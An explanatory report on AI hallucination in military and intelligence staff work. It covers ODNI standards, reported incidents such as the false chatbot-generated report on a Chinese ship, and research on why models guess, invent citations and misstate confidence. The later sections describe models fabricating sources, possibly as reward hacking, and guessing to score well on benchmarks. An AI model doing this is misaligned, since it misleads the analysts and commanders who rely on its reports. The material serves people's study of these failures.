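# Hallucination and confabulation when language models support military decisions

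## What hallucination is and where language models enter military staff work

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers written requests with new text. ChatGPT and Gemini are well-known examples. Hallucination is the usual name for output that is stated as if it were true but is false or has no support in the material supplied to the model. Some writers prefer to call this "confabulation", the psychiatric word for filling gaps in memory with invented detail, without intending to deceive.

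Hallucination matters to armed forces because a headquarters depends on documents. An analyst writes an assessment for people who have not seen the evidence, and a commander may read only a page of it. An invented detail on that page looks the same as the true details around it.

### Truth, support and omission

Suppose an observer reports that six trucks crossed a bridge at dawn, heading north, cargo unseen. A staff officer asks a model for a summary, and the model writes that six trucks carried ammunition north. The claim about ammunition is a hallucination even if it is true, because the report gives the staff no grounds for believing it.

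Two different questions are in play. Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world. Faithfulness is whether the documents supplied to the model support it, true or not. The two come apart in both directions. If the observer miscounted and only four trucks crossed, then a summary that gives six is faithful and false. (By the letter of the definition that sentence is a hallucination too, since it is false. But the error came in with the source, and anyone who checks the summary against the report will pass it.)

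A model might correctly report that an enemy brigade has eighteen howitzers but cite a numbered intelligence report that does not exist. The citation is a hallucination even though the count is correct. It does harm because it makes a guess look like reporting and leaves analysts with no source to check. Governments have already published documents with this defect. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) recounts how South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated.

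Omission is leaving out something the task required. If the summary of the bridge report drops the words "cargo unseen", every sentence in it is still true and supported, but the reader may assume that somebody looked inside the trucks. Omissions need a separate count because a sentence-by-sentence check of the output will not find them. A model graded on hallucination alone could also improve its score by writing less.

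### How a model produces text

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The battalion crossed the", the token "river" might get 0.5, "bridge" 0.2 and "piano" almost nothing. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer of n tokens is the product of the steps:

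P(answer | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful.

No step in this loop checks whether a finished sentence is true. The same computation produces both real report numbers and invented ones. Because of the randomness, the same request can also produce different answers on different days. An intelligence staff in the US Air Force's 55th Wing raised both points in a research question that Air University, the service's academic arm, published as *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The staff observed that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way, but also that the ability to summarise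 everything the agencies know on a topic is "too powerful a tool to ignore".

Many workplace systems search a document collection, add the passages they find to the request, and have the model answer from them. This is called retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model still writes one token at a time, but a reader can now check whether its answer is faithful to the retrieved passages.

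### From collection to decision

Information reaches a commander in stages. Collectors gather raw material such as intercepted communications, imagery, accounts from human sources and public websites. Linguists and other specialists translate and transcribe it and pick out what deserves attention. Analysts then write assessments of what the material means. Each staff section in the headquarters keeps a staff estimate, a running assessment of how its field, such as logistics or intelligence, affects the mission. Planners use these estimates to develop and compare several candidate plans, called courses of action, and the commander chooses one.

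Each stage shortens the output of the one before, and its staff mostly rely on that output without checking the raw material. Fewer and fewer readers can therefore recognise an error that enters early.

Models were first used in the early stages of the work. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024), Jennifer Ewbank, who ran digital innovation at the CIA until early 2024, describes the agency's use of AI to triage, translate and transcribe incoming material. She also describes Osiris, a system from the CIA's Open Source Enterprise in which a language model summarises publicly available information and answers questions through a chatbot. Ewbank adds that Osiris "does not produce analytic products" but helps specialists get through the volume of material.

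The only usage figure for Osiris dates from May 2024, when Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies used it on unclassified public or commercial data. George gave the same figure in July 2026, apparently from the same reporting. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's technology chief, told Bajak that because such models hallucinate, they are best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", and that analysts had to be able to say with certainty where a piece of information came from.

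By April 2026 the CIA had gone further and used AI in analysis itself. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One (2026). He also described planned AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agencies' standards for analysis. Ellis said the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That may be hard to ensure if the software drafts key judgments. These are the conclusions at the head of an assessment, which busy readers are most likely to read, and a draft of them will already contain many analytic choices before the analyst begins to edit.

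### GenAI.mil

Military staffs handle the later stages of the path, and they reach language models mainly through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian employees and contractors. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists its features as chat, file uploads, retrieval from documents that users supply, and answers grounded in web searches.

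Use grew quickly. Officials say about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the portal launched. Two months after the launch, the portal had passed one million unique users, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the War Department (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). In May 2026 CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user since the launch. The most informative count, from 22 September 2026, is in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, which quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

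These figures do not all agree. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said one and a half million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), which is three times Mazol's number for daily users, three months earlier. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a top official's weekly figure that is larger than the total Mazol had just given for everyone who had ever logged on. The officials must be counting different things, or one of them is wrong. Mazol's figures are the safest to use because they separate people who have tried the portal from people who rely on it. On his numbers, more than half of the workforce has tried it and about one person in six uses generative AI daily.

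As of late 2026, the portal carries models from three companies. Google's Gemini was there from the start, and the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's product, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused those terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal judge ruled that designation illegal.

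The number of people who log on to the portal is better documented than what staffs do with it. Vincent notes that the Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A task force has been reworking workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is moving the data of GAMECHANGER, a search engine over more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into the portal. Users who ask about policy will therefore increasingly get a model's answer instead of a list of documents. Harper adds that by April users had also built 100,000 agents,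 which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The three models are cleared only for sensitive but unclassified data, and staff estimates for a real operation are normally classified. For now, the portal's role is therefore in exercises, policy questions, supply paperwork and unclassified drafts, at some distance from operational decisions. However, Mazol said the department would extend frontier models, the most capable ones, to its secret and top-secret networks, where the operational estimates are.

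### What US analytic standards require

US intelligence already has standards for judging whether a model-written assessment is good enough. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 intelligence agencies, sets rules for analysis in numbered directives. Directive 203 covers the quality of analysis and Directive 206 covers sourcing. They bind the intelligence agencies, including the military ones, but not other military staff such as a battalion's supply officer. Even so, they describe an honest assessment more exactly than most documents do.

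Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine "tradecraft standards". ODNI set the first version in 2007 and approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Several are directly relevant to hallucination. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources. They must distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, so that a reader can tell "the observer saw six trucks" from "the enemy is resupplying". They must also consider alternative explanations, acknowledge significant contrary information and say when a major judgment has changed since earlier analysis.

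The treatment of uncertainty is unusually precise. An analyst who states a likelihood must take the words from one of two fixed sets, each tied to a range of probability:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
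| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale has no word for 0% or 100%. It also makes errors in wording measurable. For example, a summary that replaces "likely" with "very likely" raises the stated probability from 55–80% to 80–95%.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how well supported the judgment is, including by the amount and quality of the sources. An analyst may write that an attack is likely and then, in another sentence, that confidence is low because the judgment rests on a single informant. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

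ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, is dated 22 January 2015 in the Federation of American Scientists' list of directives. It requires a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source or a judgment depends on one. The note should cite the most original source available in usable form and must include an identifier that lets readers find and retrieve it. When an analyst cites an intelligence report, the description of the source's reliability must come from that report, and the analyst must disclose and explain any substantial change to it. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base, including which sources matter most and which corroborate or contradict each other.

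Two provisions matter for language models. The first requires an agency to keep a record of any short-lived source, such as a chat transcript, for at least a year. The drafters in 2015 presumably had conversations between people in mind, but the wording also covers a session with a chatbot. The second allows an agency, in a crisis or for time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, to send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days, by which time the commander may already have acted on it.

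ODNI's supplementary standard of 2 December 2024 covers how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting and services, including generative systems, according to Federal News Network. Such a citation shows that a model was involved, but not whether the statement is true or the sources behind it exist. An invented endnote can meet every format rule in Directive 206, with a number, a title, a date and a plausible description of the source. A reader would discover that it was invented only by trying to retrieve the document.

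## Cases in which false AI output reached a decision

In at least two publicly reported cases, a false statement from a chatbot entered an official assessment and people acted on it. The first involved the US military and a Chinese ship, and the second involved a British police force and a football match. US senators have linked a third case, a missile strike on an Iranian school, to the first, but the reported evidence suggests a different kind of failure.

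### The report on the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

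The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs US special operations in Asia and the Pacific. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest. In CNN's words, quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence" (public material with intercepted communications). The chatbot answered that the ship was carrying the nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

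All four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation. They found that the analyst had made it with AI's help and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. The ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

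The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who saw the claim in a chat window would probably have asked what it was based on. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. ODNI's 2024 standard for citing AI-generated material is meant to prevent this confusion. But officials learned about the AI only when they examined the report closely, so either the report had no such citation or nobody had paid attention to it.

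The chatbot also combined stages of work that normally involve several people. As far as the published accounts show, one analyst used it to interpret the intercepts and write the assessment, so nobody else who handled the report had any particular reason to know what the intercepts said.

### What remains unknown about the ship

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Because the intercepts were secret, either the chatbot ran on a classified network or the analyst breached security by putting secret material into a system without clearance for it. Authorised use of GenAI.mil does not fit, because the models on that portal may handle only unclassified data.

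CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, says that CNN also did not report where the ship was bound. So outsiders cannot check one source's claim that the report was "entirely false".

The exact error is even harder to determine, because "misidentified" could cover several mistakes. If the manifest listed centrifuge parts, which laboratories and dairies also use, the model might have wrongly concluded that they were for a nuclear program. It might instead have matched an intercept about one ship with another ship's manifest, or made up an item that appeared in neither. Each of these would be a hallucination, because the material did not support the claim. But someone in an intercepted call or on a public website may have falsely said that the ship carried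 nuclear components, and the model may have repeated this accurately. The error would then have come from the source. CNN's wording, which attributes the error to the chatbot, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

These possibilities call for different remedies. For example, checking the answer against its sources would catch an invented item but not a false statement that was in the intercept.

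The published accounts also leave out why officials took a second look, which matters more than the model's name for judging how safe the process is. If the rules require a second look before a boarding, a safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from the same single source as the phrase "entirely false". A boarding could have become a war only after several decisions by leaders in both Beijing and Washington. The Maritime Executive expected that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safer estimate.

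Many outlets ran the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their agreement does not confirm it. Some also changed it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN reported that the analyst wrote it and other officials found the problem.

### The official response

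Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment. AFP also asked US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and got no immediate reply. In coverage over the next few days, no US official confirmed or denied the account on the record.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes the main official reaction, a letter from Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee. The senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship case and the school strike. They also asked whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

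The letter shows that the senators took CNN's account seriously, but it adds no evidence of its own. Although senators in these posts can see classified material, they cited "a public report" and wrote of "potential AI-hallucination".

They also argued that the government had put fast adoption ahead of governance. CNN's reporting gives this some support. According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. Schuler adds that no single standard exists for verifying AI-generated information. Analysts in one command may therefore have to follow checks that analysts in another don't know about.

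### The football match that never took place

The British case is better documented. On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any visiting fans in the stadium. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on crowd safety, had decided in October to keep visiting fans out, relying on an assessment by West Midlands Police. That assessment mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and another English club, West Ham United, that had never taken place.

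Parliament's Home Affairs Committee asked where the assessment's claim about the match had come from. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the committee that his force did not use AI. In early January 2026 he said that officers had found nothing relevant in the police system for football intelligence and had then searched Google. Days later, about three months after the assessment, he corrected himself in a letter to the committee, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He wrote that he had honestly believed his earlier answer.

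Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's work and found that, besides including the invented match, the assessment overstated the threat from the Israeli fans and understated the threat to them. He also found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support the ban it wanted. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired that week.

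Given Cooke's findings, the police might well have recommended the ban without Copilot. The false match still shows how a hallucination can go unnoticed in an assessment when the people writing it already favour a conclusion. The police had little reason to doubt a detail that seemed to fit, although anyone could have disproved it in minutes with a list of past fixtures.

This case provides firmer evidence than the ship report because a named official admitted the error, identified the tool and said which claim was false. The decision also went ahead. But the case involved a police force rather than a military headquarters, and a stadium ban is easier to put right than an armed boarding. In both cases, someone asked a chatbot a factual question, put the answer into an official document, and passed the document to people who did not know that a chatbot had supplied the answer.

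### The school strike in Minab

In late February 2026, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that about 120 children were killed, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths in total.

AI was an obvious possible cause. The US military used it more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Palantir's targeting software, Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

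But the reported findings point to old data. The US had once classified the building, correctly or not, as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

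Other reporting fits this account. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed humans rather than AI. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the preliminary findings may change.

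On this evidence, the strike should not count as a hallucination case. If a model did suggest the school as a target, it was repeating what the database contained, and a model that never invented anything would have made the same suggestion. Linking the databases might have prevented the strike. An automatic comparison with a public map, which some targeting experts have proposed, might also have prevented it.

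The senators' letter treats "spurious outputs (based on outdated input data or outright hallucination)" as one problem. Outdated data and hallucination can both kill people, but an inspector general who treated them as the same fault could recommend improving the model when the military needs to improve its database.

None of this rules out AI as a contributing factor, because software that proposes a thousand targets in a day leaves people less time to check each one. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it here. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

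### What these cases show about frequency

Two cases are enough to prove that false output from a chatbot can pass through an official organisation and affect a decision. They cannot show how often it happens. The number of cases the public hears about depends on several quantities:

published cases = AI-assisted decisions × share affected by a serious false claim × share of those that someone detects × share of those that reach the press

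Only the number of published cases is known, and only roughly. Two published cases could come from four serious errors, half of which became public, or from 2,000, of which one in 1,000 did. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors, which suggests that the ship was not the only case, but it gives no number or details.

Errors that lead a commander to do nothing are also likely to be missing from the public record, even if they are just as common as errors that lead to action. The false report about the ship set off an expensive and dangerous operation, which gave officials a reason to re-examine the report. If a chatbot had instead described real weapons components as farm machinery, no aircraft would have taken off, and probably nobody would have checked the answer.

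Press reports can also blame AI too early. Albergotti describes how AI became a leading suspected cause of the school strike within days, before much evidence was available. A list of "AI failures" compiled from headlines would have included the strike.

These cases also do not show that analysts make more errors with AI than without it. In 1993, decades before analysts could use chatbots, American intelligence was wrong about the cargo of a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe. The United States said the ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none.

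To measure the rate, inspectors general would have to draw a random sample of AI-assisted reports, check each claim against its sources, and do the same for reports that analysts wrote unaided. The senators' request for undisclosed failures would lengthen the list of incidents, but it would not give a rate without a count of all AI-assisted reports. Drawing the sample would be difficult at present, because a report like the one about the ship would be left out unless somebody had recorded that AI helped write it.

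## Why language models invent facts and sound certain

The causes of hallucination are better understood than its frequency in military reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave the most developed statistical account of these causes. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the account and added an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that learning from text makes models err on rare facts, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

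### Rare facts

Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Even if every sentence in that text were true, the base model would still produce false ones. After "Captain Ortiz was born on", text almost always continues with a date. If the training text never gave Ortiz's birthday, the model can learn that a date comes next but not which one. It spreads its probability over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong.

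Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and label as true every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Leaving out two correction terms that are usually small, they proved that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

Correct spelling follows patterns, so a model is good at telling correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely misspells words. When a birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct. A 50% error rate in judging such dates means an error rate near 100% when the model writes them itself.

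To estimate how many facts are in this position, the paper borrows a method from Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the share of one-time items estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So a base model's error rate on facts without a pattern should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

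error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of facts seen once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are. With s = 0.20, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the floor is about 18%.

Much military detail is of this rare kind. A bridge's load limit or the name of a battalion's new commander may appear in a single document, or only on classified networks that a commercial model never trained on. A model can't work out such facts from general patterns. It should make fewer errors with doctrinal terms, because many manuals repeat them.

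Evidence from another field supports the link with rarity. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored 8,913 references from 0 to 1 for authenticity and relevance. Scores rose with the size of the model and with the number of publications on the topic. The largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. On their fitted curve, a model would have to be about 30 times larger to score 0.90 on the second topic. The study is correlational and covers only references, and one author co-founded the service that checked them. Still, it suggests that models will recall more about obscure subjects only if they become very much larger.

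### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove such errors. They measure progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so models continue to guess after this training.

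Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to print a different scoring rule in the question itself. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

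p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstention is better. At 95% the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, and at 90% it is zero. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, which the later version corrects), and t = 0 gives the usual benchmark.

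In the 2026 experiment, four leading models of the time answered SimpleQA with and without a safeguard, in which the model wrote two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped it. When the question included a stated penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

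Those four models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found almost no such response in twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when abstention should have gone up. Even when Moon supplied the probability that the answer was correct, so the models only had to compare it with the threshold, their decisions barely changed with the threshold.

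Kalai and colleagues could reply that larger models do better, and that their proposal is about how developers grade models, not what users type. That seems fair, but when Moon trained one small model on decisions that followed the rule, it did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training. A staff officer who adds "answer only if you are 90% certain" to a request may get more refusals, but not on the questions the model should refuse.

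### How models invent citations

The argument about rare facts does not easily explain invented citations. Authors, libraries and other papers mention most published works many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Smith and colleagues propose, more specifically, that a network encodes more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts interfere with one another. On their account, the network reproduces a fact accurately only if repetition in training has made its signal stronger than the interference. This fits an earlier finding in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) that GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word once the papers had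 more than about 1,000 citations.

When the signal is too weak, a model usually still gets the format right but gets the content wrong. Training text contains so many citations that a model learns their layout very well, then fills each slot (author, year, title, journal) with something probable for that position. This is easy to see in the smallest models. In Smith's study, the checking service could verify only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. On political science, eight of the model's nine references were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and the surname "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

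Larger models more often retrieve a real paper and get some of its details wrong. Models also attach real authors to titles that do not exist, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes. These references are harder to catch than entirely invented ones because a reader who looks up the author will find a real person in the right field.

How often a model invents facts also depends on what the user requests. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked base models and versions with further training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Requesting citations raised the fabrication rate by 41.5 percentage points more in the further-trained versions than in the base models. Requesting a longer answer had a clearly smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

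Naboulsi examined whether models learn to fabricate because graders reward answers that look well sourced. The evidence was mixed. He predicted that further training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. Simple compliance with the request could also explain the results. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changed, which neither Naboulsi nor Kalai and colleagues did. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that guessing improves a model's expected score on current tests, but how much of today's hallucination comes from that incentive is still unknown.

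Under either explanation, intelligence formats raise the risk of invented sources. ODNI's sourcing directive requires an endnote wherever the text relies on a source, so a user who tells a model to follow the directive is asking for sources whether or not the model has any. Report numbers are especially risky because they are nearly arbitrary and most appear in few documents.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

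Some researchers think better training or testing can never eliminate hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some questions. The proof lists a model's successive states during training, then constructs a set of "correct" answers that differs from each state's output on at least one question.

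Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, likewise says hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

Both sides can be right because they define hallucination differently. The proof counts every output except the one correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues treat abstention as valid. Their definition suits a headquarters better, since an honest "not known" doesn't mislead anyone. But a program that declines to answer nearly every question is not much use to a staff, so the practical problem is how many errors to accept in return for more answers.

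The theory also sorts answers only into right, wrong and abstained, and it ignores the size of an error, a simplification acknowledged in the paper. A summary that gives nineteen howitzers instead of eighteen counts the same as one that gets the enemy brigade's direction of movement wrong. Staff papers also contain hedged and partly correct judgments, which fit none of the three categories well.

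### Three signals of confidence

To abstain at the right moments, a model or the software around it needs an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Calibration is how well such estimates match results. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. ("Confidence" here means the probability that an answer is right. In ODNI's analytic standards it means how well supported a judgment is.)

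Base models invent many facts even though they are often well calibrated. A calibrated base model that has not learned Ortiz's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, which accurately reflects its lack of information. The software then picks one date and prints it in a flat statement, worded like the biographies in the training text. The reader can't see that the other 364 dates were about as likely.

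Further training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) and less so afterwards. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, cites several studies that found the same problem in other models.

A model can be well calibrated without showing a staff which answers to check. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the right and wrong answers have the same score. So researchers also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is about 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect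 separation.

Confidence can come from three places, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can do well on one signal and badly on another:

- **Internal probability** is what the model computes for the tokens of its answer. It measures the wording as well as the fact, so an answer with many possible phrasings can get a low probability even if it is right. Most chat products do not display it.
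- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. This is more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. The same applies to ODNI's fixed vocabulary. A model can write "very likely" without any calculation that puts the probability between 80% and 95%.
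- **Agreement** is how often the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. Answers without knowledge behind them tend to scatter. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, although they had told it to answer only if it knew.

Studies disagree about which signal predicts errors best. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. The models' stated confidence predicted errors very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Agreement between an answer and three further answers was a weaker predictor, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, partly because the models repeated six of their 17 errors in all three further answers. These figures are rough because there were so few errors. Rewording the request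 for a confidence score also moved the scores of 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% cut-off.

In other results, stated confidence is less reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models report nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a multiple-choice test in English and African languages. In English, stated confidence and internal probability were about equally good. In African languages, the gap was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for internal probability, both very poor.

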